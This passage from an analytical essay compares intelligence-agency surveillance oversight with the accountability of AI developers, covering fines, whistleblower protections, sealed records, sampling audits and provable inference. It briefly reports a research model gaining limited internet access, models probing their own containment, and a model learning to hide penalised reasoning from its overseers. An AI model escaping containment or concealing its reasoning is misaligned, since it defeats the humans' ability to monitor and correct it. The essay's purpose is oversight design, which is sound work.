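Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, soon after the searches for protesters and donors became public, and let it expire in 2026, when reported violations were much rarer. So the violations probably don't explain why it expired.

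The immediate causes of Section 702's expiry were political. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* also reported. Trump refused to support renewal without the SAVE America Act, a voting bill that lacked the votes to pass, according to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026). Techdirt is openly hostile to the programme, but it quotes Trump's post making this demand.

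Legislators who feared that Pulte would misuse the searches could point to the old violations, which made their fear more credible. But they were guarding against what he might do, so their vote is weak evidence of how Congress would treat an agency that broke the rules under a director it trusted.

Section 215 similarly expired in March 2020, three months after the inspector general's report on the Page applications. The renewal failed partly because the report had damaged confidence in the FBI and partly because Trump, whose campaign Page had advised, threatened a veto. An official could reasonably conclude from these two episodes that an agency's fate depends more on its political support than on its compliance rate.

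### Weakening the overseers

The bodies that find violations are themselves vulnerable. On 21 January 2025 the White House asked the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign, then fired those who refused. Just Security explains that this left the board with one active member, the Republican appointee Beth Williams, and without the quorum it needs to start new projects.

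Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had criticised the NSA's phone-record searches in 2009, ruled that the president had broken the law and ordered their reinstatement (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling that summer. It reasoned that the president could probably remove board members because they report to nobody else.

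In October the court paused the appeal until the Supreme Court decided a related case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president. The decision struck down a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of independent agencies from removal, according to *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Hsu and Totenberg, 2026).

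That makes the two members' case difficult, but it had not ended by mid-November. On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with them. Four days later, an appeals panel considered the removal of members of two obscure boards, as *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports. This board was probably one of the two.

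The board's staff still published their report on Section 702 in April 2026. They could do so because a full board had approved the project in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the result. In 2023 the board's majority, which included both LeBlanc and Felten, had recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans. The 2026 report covered only what had changed since then, and its overall assessment of the programme was favourable. The staff may well be right about the improvements, but their report lacks the public disagreement between members that made the 2023 report so useful.

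Attorney General William Barr ordered the creation of the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing in 2020, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed it in May 2025. Gizmodo, citing the *New York Times*, reported that its head had abruptly retired after a hiring freeze blocked her attempts to expand the office. The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance* noted that Congress was then debating whether to renew Section 702.

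The oversight board's staff say that the FBI moved the auditing to its Inspection Division, with the same function and the same number of auditors, seven. They now review every logged Section 702 search for an American each week, instead of checking samples as before. But the FBI lost a separate office whose head could press for more staff or take a complaint directly to the FBI's leadership. Compliance figures wouldn't reflect that loss unless the auditors later found something their new managers preferred to ignore.

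Someone also needs to be responsible for following up on findings. GAO (2026), the audit office that works for Congress, reviewed the FBI's preliminary inquiries, known as assessments. It found that the bureau had begun a new process in June 2025 for acting on the Justice Department's audit recommendations, but had not decided who would run it permanently.

### Fines for AI developers

The legal response to an AI developer's violation is mostly a fine, because no court has to approve the developer's procedures every year. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue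 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A year has 525,600 minutes, so the company was taking in about $95,000 a minute:

| Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|
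| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York) | 10.5 minutes |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | 32 minutes |
| 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion (EU) | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the maximum European fine. This comparison slightly overstates the European fine, because the EU bases it on the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company earned less. One incident can also involve several violations, and a public finding of fault might drive away a company's customers or help people who are suing it.

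The American fines are too small to have much effect on a developer's decision about whether to delay an important release. California's penalty for breaking one's own framework also gives companies a reason to write frameworks too vague to break.

### OpenAI's pauses

The most expensive known responses of 2026 were voluntary. After its August pauses over Astra, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Leaving so much computing equipment idle must have cost far more than $1 million, so the main motive can't have been fear of a state fine. It was more likely fear of a serious accident, or of the lawsuits and regulation that might follow one.

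OpenAI described the resulting controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment. Staff can order a halt, which takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job's models from producing output. OpenAI also requires a safety case, a written argument from evidence that the work is safe enough, and a review each time a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

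These changes are promising for the same reason the FBI's default setting was. A training run without an internet connection stays offline even if the person running it has forgotten the policy. The 35-second figure is also specific enough for an inspector to test with a stopwatch.

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it had fixed enough to restart, whereas the NSA had to persuade a judge in 2009. The September pause also lasted less than two weeks, so it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a six-month delay while a rival pulled ahead.

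### Powers to stop risky work

Some governments can already do more than impose fines. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict sales of a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal. An order that stopped OpenAI from selling anything for 11 days would cost it about as much in revenue as the maximum European fine, and the company could not treat such an order as a predictable cost of doing business.

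American officials have no comparable general power under a published law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, forbid them to release a model if they did not comply, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. OpenAI's revenue is about $137 million a day, so the ban on release would matter much more than the minimum fine.

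Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing that the government could block risky training and that a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. That suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes rules for its own industry, although a waiting period would bind the companies with the strongest models first.

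A power over training has a large advantage over a power to block releases, because an order issued after training has to cover many more computers and, if the model is dangerous enough, might come too late. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes a single cluster of only a few. It is also hard to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

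Barnett is mainly concerned with how governments could lose any ability to restrain AI development, for instance because chips spread too widely to track or because more efficient methods let people train dangerous models on small clusters. Under those conditions, a legal power to halt training might be unenforceable, because officials would need to know where the large training runs are before they could stop one.

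The worry that officials would abuse such a power is serious, especially when the president can remove the members of supposedly independent boards. But the administration has reportedly already held back several models through private pressure. A statute could at least require officials to publish their criteria, give the company and a judge written reasons for each order, and let the order expire unless they renewed it.

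### Do heavy penalties discourage honesty?

Harsher penalties could make violations harder to find. FBI staff already report few of their own improper searches. GAO found that the bureau also relies on self-reports to detect violations in its preliminary inquiries, and the FBI itself thinks these reports probably undercount them. An AI developer that faced a billion-dollar fine for admitting an accident would have an even stronger reason to keep quiet or avoid looking for accidents.

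The usual reply is to charge less for a prompt report. Suppose the full fine is *F*, officials have a probability *p* of discovering a violation that the company hides, and a company that confesses pays a reduced fine *R*. If it cares only about the expected fine, it will confess when

*R* < *p* × *F*.

With a 10% chance of discovery and a full fine of $1 million, the reduced fine has to be below $100,000 for confessing to be cheaper. A company offered half off would still do better to hide the violation. But if the full fine is $1.5 billion, confessing is cheaper even with a reduced fine of $100 million. A heavy penalty for concealment can therefore encourage reporting, provided that companies that report don't pay it too. Confession has other costs, such as bad press and lawsuits, so in practice the discount would have to be larger.

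American regulators have used versions of this bargain for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60. If the company found the violation another way, the agency can reduce that part by 75%.

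The environmental version suits AI developers better because it rewards them for searching for violations. A discount for reporting violations, however generous, has no effect on a company that never searches its agents' transcripts, because it has nothing to report. A developer that searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and reported what it found should pay little or nothing for a first accident. One that hid the same accident should face a fine large enough to affect a release decision. At present, only the European law allows a fine that large.

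## Checking claims without relying on the developer's word

Outside reviewers can miss a false account if everyone they ask repeats it and the files match it. An employee who knows the truth can still disclose it, or the organisation can use cryptography in advance to make any later changes to its records detectable.

### What the 2013 leaks revealed

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Wyden knew the NSA was running its phone-records programme, so he knew the answer was false, but he couldn't say so in public. Snowden's documents showed that it was false three months later, and Clapper apologised to the Senate Intelligence Committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer.

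The scrutiny that followed the leaks exposed another false assurance. The government had told the Supreme Court that prosecutors would notify any defendant who faced evidence from Section 702 surveillance, and that the defendant could then challenge the law. In February 2013 the Court relied on this when it dismissed a lawsuit by people who could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. In almost five years, no defendant had received such a notice. The Justice Department sent the first one that October.

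The leaks also gave the public a count of violations. An internal audit, which the *Washington Post* published in August 2013, found that NSA staff around Washington had broken privacy rules or court orders 2,776 times in one year, mostly by accident. Judge Walton, by then the surveillance court's presiding judge, told the newspaper that the court could not investigate such incidents itself and had to rely on what the government reported.

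### Lawful routes for intelligence employees

Critics still argue that Snowden should have complained officially. The main route dates from a 1998 law. An employee with an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of the law or a false statement to Congress, takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

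The 1998 law did not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive banned it in 2012, and a statute did in 2014. Contractors, such as Snowden, got clear statutory protection only in 2018. An employee whose agency retaliates generally has to appeal within the executive branch, because these laws give no right to sue.

Officials can also block a complaint. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting Director of National Intelligence did not send it to Congress by the seven-day deadline. Congress learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general told its intelligence committees. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

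Even a well-run channel for official complaints would probably have changed little in 2013. Complaints would have gone to inspectors general and the intelligence committees, who already knew about the phone-records programme, and the surveillance court had approved it. An official complaint helps when someone has deceived the overseers. If the overseers have agreed to the secret, an employee can only tell the public, which is usually a crime.

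### Protections for AI developers' staff

An AI researcher who reveals a company secret is more likely to face a lawsuit than prison. California and the European Union both limit what the company can do in response, though in different ways:

| | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders |
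| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's rules for frontier developers | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Whom they may tell | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the attorney general, federal authorities | The company or the authorities; the public if nobody acts within three months (sometimes six) or the danger is imminent |
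| If the company retaliates | Once the employee shows that the report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | The company must prove that it had a legitimate reason |

The California Legislature also required large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to each person who files one. Directors and officers must see the reports every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses.

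California's special protection covers few people. An engineer who comes across a falsified test while working on something else may not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis written for the California Legislature. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law also excludes external auditors, presumably including the METR team working inside Anthropic. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would cover contractors and former employees and require only that they act in good faith.

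An employee can report a violation of the state's rules without proving a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This weakens Luskin's further objection that employees will struggle to prove such a risk. The rules require a large developer to follow its own published framework, so an employee can report a faked test without showing that anybody might die. Anthropic had argued for a similar design, reasoning that existing whistleblower laws apply once lying about compliance is illegal. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations, so the engineer would have some protection.

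European law protects more people and lets them go public as a last resort, but it may do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the money makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it also shows that speaking out can cost an employee money. SiliconANGLE reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%.

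David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more relevant to published safety information because he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), his essay in the *Atlantic* complained that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch with too little time for care. He argued that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

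In the coverage, both men complained mainly about pace and culture, which gives an inspector little to check. Because they worked under the rules, their warnings are evidence that the rules may be inadequate, but much weaker evidence about whether staff broke them or falsified a report. The documents from 2013 were more useful for checking misconduct of that kind because they were the agency's own, so officials could hardly dismiss them as one employee's opinion.

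Staff silence is stronger evidence that no report was falsified when more people would have known. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023, so staff are evidently willing to speak. Suppose each person who knows about a false report has a 3% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. If five know, it is about 14%.

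When more employees can read a company's full documents, their silence about the public versions is more reassuring. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, with all full-time employees. They can notice if the public version is misleading, although they may not know whether the full version is true.

### When a leak does harm

The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Journalists published a small fraction and withheld many details, but in January 2014 the *New York Times* still posted a file with faulty redactions that exposed an NSA employee's name.

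A leaked method for breaking widely used encryption could do serious damage, and nobody could withdraw it. But an employee who thinks the company reported a weakness too late needs to disclose only the dates. Most complaints about procedure can likewise be made without revealing dangerous details, so a good whistleblower law can protect the people who make them without encouraging anyone to publish those details.

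California's SB 53 partly does this by protecting reports to officials, but it does not protect reports to the press. That leaves the same gap as in 2013. An employee worried about how a company handled a cryptographic weakness might unknowingly report it to the same federal authority that had asked for secrecy. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A sensible addition would protect an employee who gets no answer for several months and then says publicly, without revealing the dangerous details, that the company broke a rule.

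Companies can also use the danger of leaks as an excuse to punish critics. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers endangered anybody or just embarrassed the company, but an independent reviewer who saw the material could.

### Sealing a record

A company can use a cryptographic commitment to make later tampering with a file detectable without showing the file to the public. The usual tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

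Suppose a developer wants to seal the result of a safety test:

1. It writes a record of the model, the test, the date, the result and who signed it.
2. It adds a long random number and keeps both secret.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the record and the number together, and publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper.
4. Months later, an inspector asks for the record, and the company hands over the record and the number.
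5. The inspector computes the fingerprint again. If it matches the published one, nobody has changed the record since the day of publication.

The random number stops a rival from writing out the likely versions of the record, one with "passed" and one with "failed", and checking which fingerprint matches. The newspaper is a real option, since the company Surety began printing fingerprints of its customers' records in the *New York Times* classified pages in 1995.

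A developer with many records can combine their fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left to publish. This arrangement, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer later prove that one record out of a million was included by revealing that record and 20 other fingerprints, while keeping the other records secret. Publishing one fingerprint a day for all the company's records would also avoid revealing when it had found something.

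In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, but they kept the dates secret. If they had sealed a note on the day of each discovery and each report, an inspector could now confirm that nobody had changed the dates afterwards. Anthropic could also publish a fingerprint of METR's unredacted November report. If it released the redacted passages in 2028, readers could use the fingerprint to check that they hadn't been changed.

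A matching fingerprint proves that a record hasn't changed since the company sealed it, but not that the record was true or complete. If the FBI had sealed its search logs every night, the logs would still have left out every use of the filter. A dishonest company could also seal both a "passed" and a "failed" version of a test and open whichever suited it. The rules therefore need to allow only one numbered record for each event and treat failure to produce a record as a violation.

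Sealed records also make it safer for an employee to speak up. Someone who knows that record 4,812 is false can give an inspector the number without taking any documents out of the building. The company can't quietly correct the record before the inspector opens it.

Anthropic plans to have comprehensive, centralised records of its critical AI development work by January 2027. Sealing them daily would add almost nothing to the cost.

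### Opening a random sample

Someone still has to compare the sealed records with other evidence, such as computer logs or the memories of the people involved. An inspector rarely has time to check them all. Suppose a company seals 100 records, 10 of them false, and the inspector opens 20 at random. The first false record stays closed if it is one of the 80 unopened records out of 100. The second then has to be one of the other 79 unopened records out of the remaining 99, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is

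80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095.

So the inspector has about a 90% chance of opening at least one false record. If the inspector recognises a false record only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 66%. If only one of the 100 records is false, the chance of opening it is 20%. Sampling is likely to expose widespread falsification but miss a single false record, which might be the most important one, so inspectors should also open every record of a major decision.

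The company must seal the records before it learns which ones the inspector will open, or it could correct only those. It also shouldn't be able to influence the choice. Suppose a computer program picked the 20 records using the published fingerprint. Before publishing, a dishonest company could add a space to one of the records, compute the new fingerprint, and repeat until the selection missed all the false records. With a 9.5% chance each time, this would take about ten attempts on average. The inspector could prevent this by rolling dice to choose the records after the fingerprint is published.

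### Proving that a rule was followed without showing the inputs

A company can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact about a sealed record without opening it. In a common illustration, the owner of a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The owner then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the owner could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

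Modern zero-knowledge proofs replace the repeated questions with a single file that anyone can check. The best-known kind is the zkSNARK, and some are as small as 192 bytes, according to Computer Architecture Today. A borrower could use one to show that they qualify for a loan without revealing their finances.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) proposed combining zero-knowledge proofs with cryptographic commitments to demonstrate "procedural regularity", meaning that an organisation applied the rule it had announced, applied the same rule to everyone, and did not choose the rule after seeing whom it would affect.

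This could help with the US visa lottery, for example. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results because a software error had drawn about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. Under a scheme like Kroll's, the department would seal its selection program and its list of applicants before the draw, then use a random number nobody could control. Afterwards it would publish a proof that the sealed program, run on the sealed list with that number, had produced the announced winners. Applicants could confirm that the list included them without seeing anyone else's details.

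An AI developer could similarly prove that every sealed release record contains an approval dated before the launch. It couldn't prove that it had "sufficiently minimized" a risk, because no program can determine what is sufficient. The approvals could also be false. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the developer applied the rule to the sealed data, not that the data are accurate or the rule is good.

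Test scores suit this approach better than management decisions because a computer produces them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could publish a score with proof that a particular model achieved it, while keeping secret the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Readers would still have to judge whether the test measured anything important.

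### Provable inference

The company may also test one model and serve another. Users of a hosted model see only its replies. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model, skipping some of the model's layers, giving it less time to reason or reusing an old answer. An outside evaluator's findings may not apply to the altered version.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers at several other institutions. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each reply, it can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the reply came from a model with those weights. The user checks the proof on an ordinary computer and learns nothing about the weights.

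The method is much faster than earlier ones. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an older system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. FlashProve, running on one specialised chip, proved about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

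Proving with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Each proof is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Requests can be at most 1,024 tokens long (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), which rules out most work by AI agents.

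Proving only a random sample of replies could keep the extra computation manageable. Proving one reply in 1,000, chosen after the provider has sent it, would add roughly 7% to 9% to the chip time. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million replies, 1,000 random proofs would almost certainly expose it, since the chance of missing every swap is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the provider swapped only one reply in 100,000, the same number of proofs would have about a 1% chance of catching it.

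This assumes that the proof system can reproduce exactly what the provider's computers did, which is difficult. *Sable* (2026) explains that the results of ordinary AI arithmetic depend on details such as the order in which the chip adds numbers. If this changes the model's choice of one word, everything after that word changes too, so an honest provider could fail the check.

Another approach is to prove only part of each computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) describes a method that seals a record of the model's intermediate steps and then opens randomly chosen parts of it. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter language model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that also seals the computation first, but always proves the parts next to the input and output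 as well as a random selection. Both methods give weaker guarantees than a full proof because a small alteration may fall in an unchecked part.

The software that checks the proofs could also be wrong. Anthropic used a proof-checking language to verify the protocol's main security guarantees, but Pogorelec reports that this doesn't ensure that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match. Someone has to compare them by hand.

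FlashProve's published results are for Meta's model, so they don't let users verify Claude. In October, Anthropic said it had built a separate prototype that checks whether its production replies come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic and caught one rare, harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to be confident in the integrity of that traffic and the old name suggested too narrow an approach. There probably are several ways to guard against an intruder who tampers with replies, but outsiders who suspect the company itself need a check that they can run.

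None of these methods can detect a model that the company never declares. Even if a regulator demanded a proof for every reply from an approved model, the company could run another model on different chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting in May, describes early work on using sensors to infer what chips are doing from their power use. These readings are too crude to identify a model, but they might reveal that a data centre is doing far more work than its owner reported.

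## What a record of compliance cannot show

Compliance rates, random samples and cryptographic proofs all check whether an organisation followed its rules. An organisation could pass every check and still do harm if its rules permit something they should forbid.

By 2013 the NSA had corrected its worst breaches of the surveillance court's conditions for its phone-records programme, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found no sign of bad faith. The agency was still collecting the calling records of most Americans, and full compliance would have meant only that it was doing so in the way the court had approved.

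### "Can we?" and "Should we?"

Margo Schlanger, a law professor and former civil liberties official at the Department of Homeland Security, called even perfect compliance "too paltry a goal" in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014). She argued that the NSA asked whether it could lawfully do something but neglected to ask whether it should. She calls this approach "intelligence legalism", in which the rules have the status of law, a court enforces some of them, and lawyers have a large say in decisions.

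Schlanger credits this system with helping to end the lawlessness that came before it. But none of the laws involved requires anyone to weigh a programme's benefits against its harm to privacy. The Constitution sets a minimum, and judges are wary of declaring new rights because a right leaves little room for compromise. FISA requires the NSA to limit what it keeps and shares about Americans, but only as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. A programme can therefore cause a large loss of privacy for a small gain in intelligence without anybody breaking a rule.

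Schlanger argues in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State* that compliance work can also crowd out the question of whether a programme is wise. Hundreds of people spent most of their working days on compliance and oversight, but only two of more than a dozen offices had a role in policy, and those were the newest and smallest. A court's approval also makes a programme look wise as well as lawful, so critics have to allege illegality to get attention. When the oversight board declined to call Section 702 illegal in 2014, its report had little influence. Peter Shane, reviewing the article for Jotwell, quotes its prediction that so much legal activity tends to produce "nearly symbolic compliance", especially when the president cares about the programme.

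The claim that compliance work crowds out policy work is the least certain part of this argument. The count of offices shows that compliance got more staff than policy did, but not that those staff would otherwise have worked on policy. Published violations have also sometimes led to debate about the policy itself, as they did before the House's tied vote on requiring a warrant.

Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer, thought Schlanger gave the agencies too much credit. Granick argued in Just Security's *The Surveillance State’s Legalism Isn’t About Morals, It’s About Manipulating the Rules* that officials decided what they wanted and then found lawyers to approve it. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised domestic surveillance before the Justice Department had analysed its legality. The attorney general certified the programme on the day he learned of it,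 and nobody at the NSA was allowed to read the legal memos. James Clapper later defended his false answer to Senator Wyden by giving "collect" his own meaning, roughly that of taking a book off the shelf and reading it. Granick wanted to make the agencies obey the existing rules first and then look for better ones.

That order seems right for an organisation that redefines words in secret. But much of Granick's evidence comes from the years just after 2001, and Granick accepts that the NSA later built a large compliance department and took it seriously. Schlanger's criticism applies best to an organisation at that stage.

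An AI developer's safety framework mostly covers whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its capabilities. It seldom covers whether the company should train a model that can break widely used encryption, or how quickly the company should build the next one. Jacob Coxon's complaint on leaving Anthropic was about this kind of question. Anthropic also dropped a question of this kind, about how it divides its computing power, from METR's assessment.

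### Judging whether a programme is worth having

Overseers can ask Schlanger's question if their mandate includes it. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) judged the programme's value separately from its legality. After the Snowden leaks, the intelligence agencies had listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which surveillance "contributed to a success story", 12 of them involving the phone records. The board studied those 12 in depth, using classified briefings and documents. It asked what the records had added in each case and whether investigators could have got the same result from a narrower request.

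| What the phone records might have done | Cases the board found |
|---|---|
| Shown that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an emergency | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

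Some cases are counted more than once. The best-known is a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA found the plotter by monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's email. The phone records later yielded a previously unknown number for an accomplice whom the FBI had already identified by other means.

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated him before, and his phone number had already come up in other open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court reviewed the classified record and found that officials' public statements had, if anything, overstated how much the programme contributed to the case against him.

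Three of the board's five members recommended ending the programme. Rachel Brand dissented, arguing that its main benefit was having the records immediately available when the next large plot emerged, so seven quiet years proved little. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority had focused too much on thwarted attacks, because a tool that spares investigators a false lead is also useful. Cook also wanted the agencies to develop measures of each programme's value.

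The board's method would work on an AI developer. If a company defends the secret internal use of a powerful model by saying it speeds up safety research, a reviewer could ask for the dozen best examples and check whether a weaker model would have been enough.

The board had more trouble with Section 702. In 2023 it split over its recommendations, as IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks* describes. It concluded that the programme made the country safer, but that the government had not shown that the value of searches for Americans matched their risks. According to passages that the Brennan Center picked out, the FBI struggled to give examples of those searches' unique value in criminal investigations, and the government could not name one prosecution that came from them. The president's intelligence advisers (PIAB) examined the value of the same searches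 that year and opposed requiring a warrant. Two bodies with security clearances had looked at much the same secrets and disagreed, so a published verdict on value needs to come with reasons much more than a compliance rate does.

The record still gives Schlanger some support. The oversight board had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the first leaked story appeared. By the time Congress ended the phone-records programme, the board and an appeals court had both called it illegal, so nobody can tell whether the finding about its value alone would have led Congress to end it.

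Some proposals would make officials face the question earlier. Schlanger's *Infiltrate the NSA*, in Democracy Journal, called for more insiders who care about civil liberties and for giving them more power. *Too Many Secrets?* (Bellaby, 2019) borrows tests from the ethics of war. A secret would have to have a just cause, do no more harm than it prevents, and be a last resort. An agency would have to make that case to an independent body before keeping the secret, whereas now outsiders have to argue for its release. AI developers could adopt this kind of review without waiting for a law.

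### Auditing what is easy to check

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) that the public expects more from audits than they can deliver, and that audits damage organisations by imposing their own values on them. An auditor usually can't observe whether a hospital or a school is doing good work, so the organisation sets up controls and produces records, and the auditor checks those. According to LSE, Power's university, one result was that organisations adopted numerical measures of performance to become "auditable". Staff then have a reason to improve the numbers, whether or not the work improves.

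In 2019, for example, the FBI added a box to its search software for entering the reasons for a search. This gave auditors a record to review, but the violations continued.

Cryptographic checks could have the same effect on AI developers. If regulators reward companies for what they can prove, managers will probably spend more time getting approvals dated before launch and less time arguing about the risk.

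Critics complained that Power had not explained how these effects persist. In response, *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) argues that the audit trail, the routine of leaving records for a future checker, gradually shapes the people who produce it. This could literally happen to an AI model, since a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning might learn to leave the penalised content out.

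The best reply to Power is an experiment that the economist Benjamin Olken published in 2007, covering more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned that government auditors would certainly check their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. To find out how much money had gone into each road, Olken had engineers dig samples out of the surface and estimate the cost of the materials and labour. Making an audit certain reduced the share of money that went missing by about eight percentage points.

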